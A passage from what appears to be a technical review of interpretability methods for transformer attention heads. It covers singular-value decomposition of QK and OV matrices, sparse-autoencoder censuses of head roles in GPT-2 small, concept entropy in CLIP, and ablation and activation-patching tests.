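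$$\begin{pmatrix} b_Q^{T} b_K & b_Q^{T} W_K \\ W_Q^{T} b_K & W_Q^{T} W_K \end{pmatrix}$$

and placing it between the two extended vectors gives exactly the model's own score, before scaling. They did the same for the OV matrices, giving each head an equal share of the layer's output bias, which raises the rank from 64 to 65. An MLP layer has a nonlinear function in the middle, so they treated its input and output matrices separately.

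Next they gave each singular direction a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its singular value. When the mask turns down a direction in an OV or MLP matrix, the method replaces the removed part with what the same direction would have carried on a corrupted prompt, one with a small change that alters the right answer. A direction with a mask of zero therefore still passes on realistic values, but they contain no information about the correct answer. In the QK matrices, the method only scales the directions down, because combining two prompts in one softmax would produce misleading attention scores.

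The model's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p \,\|\, p_m\,\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

Here $p$ is the full model's next-token distribution and $p_m$ is the masked model's. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match. The second term penalizes every direction the mask leaves on, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. At the end, a direction counts as kept if its mask value is above 0.01.

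Ahmad and colleagues used three tasks. One was the indirect-object task with Mary and John. In the greater-than task, the model has to complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the pronoun task, it has to continue "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
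| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

On the indirect-object task, about 9% of the directions reproduce most of the behaviour, but accuracy drops by nine percentage points, so the other 91% were contributing something. The greater-than result is much weaker, with an exact match of 0.33. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure, since any later year is correct and the masked model could pick a different valid one, but we can't tell how much without an accuracy figure. The result is still poor support for the claim that these directions preserve the model's behaviour on that task.

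The learned masks did better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values, or random ones. The top direction of head 7 in layer 11 (head 11.7) shows why size is a bad guide. It has a singular value of 22.07 and writes towards "herself", "her" and "she", but its average activation is 0.755 in prompts about men and 0.774 in prompts about women. It therefore pushes towards feminine words about equally in both cases, which doesn't help the model choose between "he" and "she", and training set its mask almost to zero.

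Ahmad and colleagues also ran a causal test on the pronoun directions in the OV matrices. In each prompt they replaced the activations of these directions with the averages from prompts of the other gender, and added the change to the final residual stream. This switched 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". The paper's claim of perfect control depends on amplifying the change. Doubling it raised the figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five raised both to 100%. Amplified results are less informative, because a large enough push along any vector that favours "she" over "he" will change the answer.

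### Inside a name mover

Head 6 in layer 9 (head 9.6) is one of the three name movers that Wang and colleagues identified in the indirect-object circuit. Ahmad and colleagues examined directions 1, 7 and 28 of its QK matrix and attributed a different function to each.

| Direction | Proposed job | Contribution to the attention score | Mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the start of the text | Very high for the first token, negligible or negative for the others | 0.53 |
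| 7 | Separate entities from actions | Average of +3.52 for entities such as "Jerry" and −4.44 for actions such as "went" | 0.64 |
| 28 | Pick out prominent names | 4.05 to 5.68 for first mentions of names, 0.50 for "the" and 0.15 for "of" | 0.97 |

Direction 28 has the highest mask value of the three despite having by far the lowest rank in the spectrum. It tends to favour the first mention of a name, giving "Kevin" 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. But the label isn't a perfect fit, because "and" gets between 2.92 and 3.85, more than the second "Kevin".

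I hesitate to count these as three roles. Directions 7 and 28 both steer attention towards names, which is the QK half of the name-mover role already attributed to the whole head. Direction 1 may be a default, because many heads attend to the first token when nothing else draws their attention. The dissection does add detail about how the head finds names, which a single label would hide. But it covers only where head 9.6 attends, so it doesn't show whether the head copies anything besides names.

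Other heads in the same study cast doubt on the idea that each direction has its own job. In head 9.9, another name mover, directions 1 and 7 both detect the start of the text. In head 9.1, six directions each give the most attention, in 73–100% of prompts, to the year that the greater-than task depends on. One of the six does so in 90.9% of prompts but has a mask value near zero, so a direction can have a clear description and still be unnecessary. Direction 20 of head 10.0 favors the indirect object in only 54–59% of cases, little better than choosing between two names at random.

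Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the causal units. The computation a task needs may be spread over weaker directions or combinations of them. Their masks can only scale the directions SVD produces. If a task uses a direction halfway between two singular directions, the mask has to keep both, along with anything else they carry. Other methods avoid this by learning their own rank-one pieces, called parameter subcomponents.

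### When singular directions match features

Experiments on a toy model give reason to expect singular directions to be meaningful, at least under certain conditions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) added an attention head to the kind of toy model that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition, which let them compare the features and the weights directly. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and they trained the head to attend whenever one feature was present in the attending token and another in the attended token. After training, the QK matrix had a single large singular value, and its two directions lined up with the two features.

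They also proved a theorem about this case. If $x_1$ is the feature that the head should respond to in the attending token, and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur there, then the trained matrix has rank one and its left direction is

$$u_1 \propto (X X^{T})^{-1} x_1$$

$u_1$ points in the direction of $x_1$ when the features spread evenly through the space, but otherwise it tilts away. Suppose there are only two features, 60 degrees apart in two dimensions. The formula puts $u_1$ perpendicular to the second feature, which is 30 degrees away from the first. This makes sense for a detector, since it responds to the first feature and ignores the second. But a researcher who took $u_1$ for the direction of the first feature would be off by 30 degrees.

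Matching several features at once is harder because singular directions are perpendicular, so they can only line up with features that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Features in superposition overlap. Franco and colleagues trained a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where 20 pairs of features mattered to the head. During training, the 40 features in those pairs moved apart until they were close to perpendicular, and all of them aligned with singular directions. The required strengths of the pairs all differed, ranging from 26 down to 7, so this run did not test the case where equal strengths leave SVD's directions undetermined. The toy model also had only one head. In a real model, many heads share the residual stream, and there may not be room for all of their features to be perpendicular.

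Researchers cannot see a real model's features directly, so Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular directions match features in GPT-2 and Pythia. If they match, a few directions should account for most of the score when a head attends strongly to a token. Franco and colleagues found this pattern, which they call sparse attention decomposition. It is consistent with a match, but it does not establish what any of the directions means.

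### The directions that real inputs use

A large singular value shows only that a direction *could* have a strong effect. Suppose every token that a head might attend to contains the same amount of $v_k$. The direction then adds the same number to every score, and softmax gives the same result as before. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, therefore score each QK direction by

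$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(u_k \cdot x)\;\mathrm{Var}(v_k \cdot x)}$$

where the variances measure how much the tokens in a sample of real inputs differ along each side of the direction. If either variance is zero, so is the score. The effective rank of a head is then the smallest number of directions that make up a chosen share of the total.

In the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model tested on answering questions about a passage, a 70% share required an average of 29 of the 64 directions. Removing the rest lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, from 83.01 to 82.85. Applying the same threshold to layers 4 to 7 lowered the score to 52.23. The spare directions are therefore a property of particular layers, and we can't assume that every head has them.

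Ranking the directions by singular value alone did far worse than the score that used real inputs. On a second set of questions, about news articles, it kept roughly ten more directions per head in layers 4 to 7 and reached an F1 of only 20.73, against 59.77. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They ignored singular values and compared heads by the overlap of the subspaces the heads read from and write to. In GPT-2 small, this picked out the heads with known labels better than an older measure that gives more weight to directions with large singular values. They also note that giving each head one label was a simplification. Head 10.7, for example, is a negative name mover that also scores highly as an induction head.

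An effective rank measured on data applies only to the inputs used to measure it, and the same is true of a head's role. Sanyal and colleagues found spare directions in the early and middle layers of models for sentiment and image classification, but in the late layers of question-answering models. The models differed as well as the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Within one model, sample size mattered little. For RoBERTa's last four layers, the F1 score varied by only 0.25 as the sample grew from 100 to 19,548 examples.

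Many current models use RoPE, which encodes word order by rotating queries and keys according to their position. The effective QK matrix is then $W_Q^{T} R_D W_K$, where the rotation $R_D$ depends on the distance $D$ between the two tokens, so no single decomposition is exact for every distance. Sanyal and colleagues decompose the matrix for $D = 0$ and use the result as an approximation, which worked reasonably well in Llama-2-7B. Removing the directions it marked as spare in layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to 5.58, while the same procedure in layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11.

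### Heads as gated channels

A role needs both halves of a head, so labels for QK directions have to be combined with labels for OV directions. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, describe a head as a channel with gates. Information passes from one token to another only if the two tokens match on some QK direction and the source token also contains something that the OV matrix reads. If $h$ is the source token's vector and the OV matrix has singular values $\omega_j$ and read directions $v_j$, the length of what it can write is

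$$\sqrt{\sum_j \omega_j^2\,(v_j \cdot h)^2}$$

before the attention share scales it down. They used a language model to write descriptions of the top three directions of each kind for every head in Llama 3.2-1B.

Head 25 in layer 11 has several directions related to holidays, but it also has unrelated directions for what Cho and colleagues call "position localization", so they argue that naming it a Halloween head would be a mistake. Its second QK direction links words about festivals to words about months and seasonal events. Its top two OV directions respond to Christmas and to "pumpkin spice and Halloween celebrations". When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head attends back to "Halloween" and brings information from it to "pumpkin". This attention weakened when Cho and colleagues set the singular value of the second QK direction to zero, as expected from the descriptions.

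This is better evidence than the dissection of head 9.6 that one head can have several roles, because the descriptions are less alike and the researchers intervened on one of the directions. It is still incomplete, because the experiment measured the direction's effect on the head's own attention pattern but not on the model's output. The weights also do not pair any QK direction with a particular OV direction. Once the holiday match has drawn attention to a token, all of the OV directions act on whatever that token contains. SVD therefore gives separate lists of places to attend and things to copy, and researchers need real inputs to find out which entries work together.

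The descriptions of the holiday directions scored between 0.93 and 1.00 at predicting which texts would activate them, where random guessing scores 0.143. Many of the singular directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues warn against taking high scores as proof that the directions are meaningful, since earlier work found that the same technique can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. They also accept that one direction may have several meanings and that one feature may be spread over several directions.

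Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) looked at individual prompts instead of whole heads in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Whenever a head attended to a token, they split the cause into *signals*. Each signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction of the head's QK matrix. They then removed the most influential signals until the attention fell below a threshold. Across three models and three tasks, the parts of these signals that mattered to a head usually lay along one singular direction. This supports using singular directions to explain attention, at least on short test sentences.

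Far fewer of the signals had a usable description. On the indirect-object task, 63% did in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The standard was also fairly low, since a signal passed if a language model accepted its description significantly more often for texts that activated it strongly than for random texts. The signals that failed might have meanings that the technique cannot put into words, or no single meaning.

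The method also showed that the trigger for head 9.9 of GPT-2 small changes with word order, a difference the head's label doesn't reflect. When the indirect object comes second in the opening clause, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head finds "Kelly" through a signal that marks the second item in a pair. When the indirect object comes first, that signal would point to the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. In both cases it moves the right name to the output, and that output is used in the same way.

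### Specialised heads in vision models

Some spectral evidence is consistent with single roles. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) examined two image models with the same basic architecture, one trained on labelled images and one, DINOv2, trained without labels. It split every token's vector into an average for the layer, a part that depends only on the token's position in the image, and a remainder that reflects the image's content. It then used 5,000 images to measure how much each part contributed to every QK direction.

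Most directions dealt mainly with either content or position, whereas generalists would mix the two in similar proportions. Some matched content with content, such as one part of an object with another, while others dealt almost purely with position. Whole heads showed the same pattern when the study added up their directions, and it concludes that analyses of single heads are "not fundamentally incomplete".

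The study also gives an example of how little can be learned about roles from a flat spectrum. DINOv2's heads had a higher stable rank than the other model's, so they spread their strength over more directions, but their directions were slightly more specialised.

This is good evidence that heads divide the work between them, but the categories are very broad. A head that matched eyes to faces and wheels to cars would count as a pure content head, although most researchers would say it has two roles. By the same standard, L12H0 would probably count as specialised, because continuing a sequence and forming an acronym both depend mainly on what the words are. The finding is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' claim that a head contains several finer functions, because the two studies divide a head's work at very different levels of detail.

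## Sparse-dictionary tests: counting the features a head writes

Singular value decomposition gives a head in GPT-2 small at most 64 directions, all perpendicular to each other. If a head writes hundreds of different things in overlapping directions, the decomposition can't give each one its own direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has neither limit, because its dictionary can have far more entries than the activations have dimensions, and the entries can point in any direction. Researchers can then list the entries, called *features*, that a head writes and judge whether they belong to one job.

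### How a sparse autoencoder divides a layer's output

Let $z$ be the activations to explain. An SAE first computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature, then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the features' directions $d_i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot z + c_i), \qquad \hat z = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $b$ are all learned. Training adjusts them to minimise the average of

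$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features so that only a few are on at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for this. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that the directions $d_i$ must have length one, since the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. A newer design called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths on each input.

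Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of the 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small. Each head in a layer produces a vector of 64 numbers, which the output matrix then turns into an addition to the residual stream. They trained each SAE on the 12 heads' vectors joined end to end, or 768 numbers per token, because the heads' contributions are summed once the output matrix has been applied and can no longer be told apart. They used one SAE per layer instead of one per head so that it could also find features that several heads write together. Most of the SAEs had 24,576 features, and those for layers 5 and 7 had 49,152.

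Because the heads occupy separate stretches of $z$, each feature direction $d_i$ splits into 12 slices, one per head. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}$$

If a feature has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6 in two heads and nothing in the others, their shares are 0.57 and 0.43. These shares come from the weights and are the same for every input. To find out which heads turned a feature on in a particular sentence, you can split the encoder's dot product instead:

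$$w_i \cdot z = \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z_k$$

Each term is the amount by which head $k$ pushed the feature up or down before the ReLU.

Some features get almost all their weight from one head, while others are spread across several. For example, a layer 2 feature that responds just after the name "Dave" gets at most 0.18 of its weight from any single head. These shares don't account for the output matrix, which can shrink a head's output so much that the head adds little to the residual stream even if it has a large share of a feature.

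### The census of 144 heads

Kissane and colleagues used the shares to examine every head in GPT-2 small. For each head, they took the ten features in which it had the largest share. An annotator inspected the text that activated each feature most, the earlier tokens the feature drew on, and the next tokens it promoted. A head was a candidate for a single role only if all ten features were closely related.

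| Annotator's judgment of the ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Anything else | 118 |

The claim that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two jobs comes from a count in which 14 of the 144 heads, just under 10%, did only one. Ignoring one or two stray features lowers the 90% figure to 85%.

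Kissane and colleagues regard unrelated features as good evidence that a head has no single role, but ten related features as only weak evidence that it has one. Ten is a small sample, and features from one prominent role could fill it while the head's other roles go unseen. The researchers therefore describe their result as a lower bound on the proportion of heads with several roles.

The census gives a lower bound on the share of heads with several roles only if the stray features are real. A head passes only if all ten of its features look related, so a few errors can change the result. If each feature of a head with one role had an independent 5% chance of looking unrelated because of a fault in the SAE or an annotator's mistake, the head would pass only 60% of the time. In a separate check, Kissane and colleagues found no clear explanation for about 20% of randomly sampled features.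 At that error rate, a head with one role would pass 11% of the time, which is close to the pass rate in the census. This is a worst case, since many heads failed because they had several groups of features that each made sense. But the pass rate alone can't show whether most heads have several roles or the test is noisy.

The annotator also had to decide how broadly to define a role. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the general subject of the text and promote related words. Some of the subjects were unrelated, so the annotator classed the head as polysemantic, but noted that "context head" would be a plausible single label. Head 8.1, by contrast, has features for copying different prepositions, such as "with", "for" and "on", which the annotator grouped under one description. Head 3.0 was already well established as a duplicate token head in the indirect-object circuit, and eight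 of its ten features fitted that label.

### Checking the features without an autoencoder

Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2, one of the heads that failed, with a method that did not depend on the SAE. The head's top features suggested two behaviours. One is promoting a digit that appeared earlier, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8". The other is helping to predict the apparently random characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/" in a web address.

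They wrote a synthetic dataset for each behaviour and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. On both datasets, removing head 10.2 increased the model's prediction error more than removing any other head did. This is good evidence that the head matters to both tasks. It doesn't establish that the two behaviours are separable, because the experiment removed the whole head each time, and a single broad operation for strings that aren't ordinary words might help with both. The result also covers only one head and two behaviours that its features had already suggested, so it can't confirm the verdicts on the other heads that failed.

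Another experiment gives some reason to trust the features, which revealed a real difference between two known induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 suggested that it specialises in cases where at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. On random repeated tokens, its average attention to the token that should come next rose from under 0.3 to over 0.7 as the match grew longer than one token, while head 5.5 was already at 0.7 with a single match. Kissane and colleagues then took real examples of long matches and changed the second-to-last matching token. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

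Kissane and colleagues also answered a question about the indirect-object circuit. Earlier researchers knew that its induction heads pass on a position, but not how they represent it. Three features in layer 5 suggested that the representation depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra filler text but the same order relative to "and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, relative to setting the outputs to zero. When the replacement sentences differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", it retained about 43%.

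### Dictionary size and feature splitting

These experiments support particular features, but the number of features doesn't measure the number of roles, because it depends on the size of the dictionary. When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad feature often divides into several narrower ones, a process called *feature splitting*. One small dictionary had a single feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger one had separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

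Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives the correct list of features. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing information. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for "make sure" that resembled nothing in the 768-feature dictionary.

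The larger dictionaries had a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine can have a separate feature for every combination, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, using both incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ to rebuild the same vector, so its penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty pushes training towards the combined feature, which hides the fact that the network represents colour and shape separately.

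Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine simpler ones by training a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features were not simple combinations. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

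Feature splitting is also weak evidence about the network itself. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning necessarily splits hierarchies because it assumes that activations are sparse sums of parts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a finer set of features could reflect structure in the model or could just score better on the training objective. It also describes the opposite error, *hedging*, in which a dictionary that is too small merges things that often occur together into one feature. Hedging could make a head with two roles look as if it had one.

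The census is partly protected from splitting, because the annotator judged whether features were related instead of counting them. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token comes next by induction", including one just for "board". Counting these features would assign hundreds of roles to heads that may apply one rule. But splitting can still distort a list of ten. If one of a head's roles has split into 200 narrow features and another is still a single feature, the first may take every place on the list, and the head will wrongly pass as having one role. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream, so it is unclear how often this happens with attention outputs.

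### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE never rebuilds the activations exactly. The remainder, $z - \hat z$, has no features and so no labels, and any role that lies mostly in it will be missing from the census. Kissane and colleagues measured how much this matters by running GPT-2 small with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. If $L$ is the model's normal prediction error, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the error with the rebuilt activations and $L_0$ the error with the activations set to zero, the share of the loss recovered is

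$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L}$$

In layer 0, the reconstruction avoided 99% of the damage done by setting the layer's whole output to zero, but in layer 8 it avoided only 76%. Zeroing the output is a harsh baseline, so these percentages may be higher than they would be in a comparison with average activations.

The average can hide larger gaps on a particular task. On the indirect-object sentences, the SAEs for layers 1 to 6 preserved the model's preference for the right name, but those for layers 0, 7 and 8 weakened it. In the last layers, the rebuilt activations strengthened the preference while changing the model's predictions in other ways. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries lack features for the negative name movers, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the census would underrepresent a known role in those layers.

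Rare roles are probably the easiest to miss. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. A head that occasionally does something unusual could therefore look more uniform than it is.

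The census also selects features in which one head has the largest share, so it favours features that belong to that head alone and misses what the head does jointly with others. Methods such as low-rank sparse attention, which replaces a layer's heads with a larger set of simpler learned units, are designed to capture this joint work.

The dictionary also describes only what a head writes and does not directly show where it attends. For MLP layers, there is evidence that ignoring the input makes the features worse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model whose neurons were specialised enough to serve as known units. A *transcoder*, which learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, recovered directions 52.6% more similar to the neurons' own than those from an SAE that only reconstructed the output. Whether the same holds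 for attention is an open question, but the result is a reason to be cautious about roles inferred from outputs alone.

### The narrow space that attention layers write to

Attention outputs have a lower effective rank than MLP outputs or the residual stream, which affects how many features an SAE finds in them. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 10 million activation vectors from each of several places in Llama-3.1-8B and other models, and calculated effective rank as the exponential of the spectrum's entropy. It was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama, keeping 39.1% of the attention output's dimensions recovered 99% of the loss, whereas MLP outputs needed 95.3%.

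A low rank does not limit the number of features, since superposition allows many features to share a few dimensions. The source of the low rank matters more for the census. Wang, Ge and colleagues traced much of it to the output matrix, which compresses what the heads produce, but Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on the vectors *before* that matrix. If two features have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the output matrix $W_O$ almost erases the difference between them, so that $W_O(d_1 - d_2) \approx 0$, the SAE would list two features, but later layers would receive nearly the same vector from both. The count could therefore overstate how many distinct things a head writes.

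The low rank is also associated with *dead features*, which never activate on any of 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of one million features trained on Llama's attention outputs, 87% were dead, leaving about 130,000 live features. Wang, Ge and colleagues reduced the proportion of dead features to under 1% by starting the features inside the directions that attention outputs use and changing the training algorithm. They describe a strong correlation between low rank and dead features, but say the mechanism is still unresolved. Researchers comparing head censuses across dictionaries need to use the number of live features rather than the nominal size.

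### Features from untrained networks

A more basic worry is that an SAE may produce features that look meaningful even if the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of the normal models and of copies with random weights. A language model then described each sampled feature, and they scored the description by whether it helped the same language model recognise the tokens that activated the feature.

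In many settings, especially in the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. One possible reason is that language is already sparse before the network processes it. If an input is a sum of a few features, $\sum_j a_j v_j$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $\sum_j a_j\,(W v_j)$, a sum of equally few features with new directions. An SAE can find this structure even if $W$ is random. Heap and colleagues used toy models to show that this could happen, and that random networks might also make their inputs sparser, but they didn't settle which explanation applies.

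Features in random networks tended to respond to only one token or a few at every depth, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as you would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, but stress that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

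This affects some parts of the census more than others. Features for induction, or for names that came before "and", depend on relations between tokens and have passed tests that don't involve an SAE. But Kissane and colleagues found mainly simpler features in layers 0 to 3, many of them tied to a single token or pair of tokens, and a random network might produce similar ones. A head with random weights would pass on a mixture of information about many unrelated tokens. Its top ten features would probably look unrelated, so the census would class it as having several roles even though it had learned none. Repeating the census on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights would show how much of the 90% comes from this effect.

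Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran a related test in which they restricted the SAE instead of the model. They fixed or nearly fixed parts of it at random values and trained the rest on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of making targeted edits to the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal SAEs. An SAE can therefore produce readable features and successful edits even when its directions are largely arbitrary. An experiment on the head itself, like the one on head 10.2, is better evidence about the head's roles than a high score for its features.

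### Concept entropy in a vision-language model

*DeAR* offers a numerical alternative to an annotator's judgment and doesn't use an SAE. Its clustering of the phrases that describe heads in CLIP's image network gave 12 groups, from which the researchers selected colour, shape, texture, object and location as the core attributes. They assign each phrase to the group whose meaning is closest. If $P_j$ is the fraction of a head's phrases in group $j$, its *concept entropy* is

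$$H = -\sum_j P_j \log_2 P_j$$

A head scores 0 if all its phrases belong to one group, 1 if they divide equally between two groups, and 2 if they divide equally among four. Head 10 in layer 12 counts as a colour head because its phrases include "a charcoal gray color" and "image with a yellow color". Head 0 in the same layer counts as a location head because it has phrases such as "photo taken in Barcelona".

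Low scores mark heads that specialise in one attribute, intermediate scores mark "mixed" heads, and high scores mark "generalization" heads. The generalization heads, not the mixed heads, therefore have the most varied phrases.

A head labelled "mixed" has phrases in more than one group, but it may still have only one role, just as a head with many output directions may. For example, a head that always copied an object's most striking property would have phrases about colour, shape and texture but would follow a single rule. A head with a low score could also have more than one role, since it could do two different things with colour. The score treats all pairs of groups alike, so a mixture of shape and texture counts as much as a mixture of texture and location. Every phrase also has to go in a group, even if it fits none of them well.

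Some evidence suggests that the labels are useful. *DeAR* adapts CLIP to new classification tasks by adding learned tokens for the five attributes, and uses the labels to decide which heads can exchange information with them. Colour heads, for instance, can access only the colour token, while mixed heads can access all five and generalization heads none. Over 11 datasets, this scored 82.72 on a measure that combines accuracy on classes seen in training with accuracy on new ones, compared with 80.93 when every head was treated as mixed and 80.68 when every head was treated as a generalization head. Varying access between heads therefore helped, but both alternatives treat all heads alike, so the comparison doesn't establish that each head had the right label. Shuffling the labels among the heads would test this better.

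Another study of image transformers suggests that the boundaries between heads may matter less than such labels imply. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) measured whether a few of a layer's 12 heads dominated its activity and its effect on the model's classifications. It then divided the same dimensions into 12 random groups and repeated the measurement. The real heads were only slightly more specialised than the random groups, and the difference was well within the variation across the dataset. This measure would miss heads that are equally active but handle different attributes, so the result doesn't directly contradict *DeAR*. The same control would be useful for concept entropy, because if random groups of dimensions had equally focused phrases, a low score would be weak evidence that the head is a meaningful unit.

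## Causal tests: what changes when a component is removed

Spectral tests describe what a head's weights allow it to move, and dictionary tests describe what it writes. Causal tests change a component's output while the model runs and measure the effect on the answer. The result depends on what researchers replace the original output with, and each kind of replacement supports a different claim about the component's role.

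### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

*Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros, which also removes any constant part that later layers depend on.

*Mean ablation*, the method Wang and colleagues preferred, replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This keeps what is constant across the set and removes what varies, so the choice of set determines what the test measures.

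*Resampling ablation* replaces a component's output with its output on another real input. The replacement is realistic, but nothing changes if both inputs share the property that the component tracks.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that the model had to judge. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing $a$ with a value $v$ gives a dose of

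$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has for the opposite statement. Suppose the activation is 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0 for both. Zero ablation, which sets it to 0, gives a dose of −2 for the true statement, pushing the activation past its value for the false one. For the false statement, the dose is +2, so zero ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

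The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits for copying sequences of random words drawn from different frequency ranges. It started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for every range, then added connections that appeared for only one. In Pythia-1.4B, these additions raised accuracy by 0.756 when resampling replaced everything outside the circuit, by 0.141 with mean ablation and by 0.004 with zero ablation. Zero ablation left the larger models near chance whatever the circuit contained, so someone who used it alone would have concluded that the added connections did nothing.

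### Patching between two prompts

Resampling is most informative when the two inputs differ in only one respect. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted version with a different answer, then repeat one run with a single activation copied from the other. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary for the clean answer. *Denoising* copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore that answer.

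Corrupting a head and restoring it can give different results about whether that head matters. If two heads both copy the right name and either is enough, corrupting one changes little, but restoring one when both are corrupted brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

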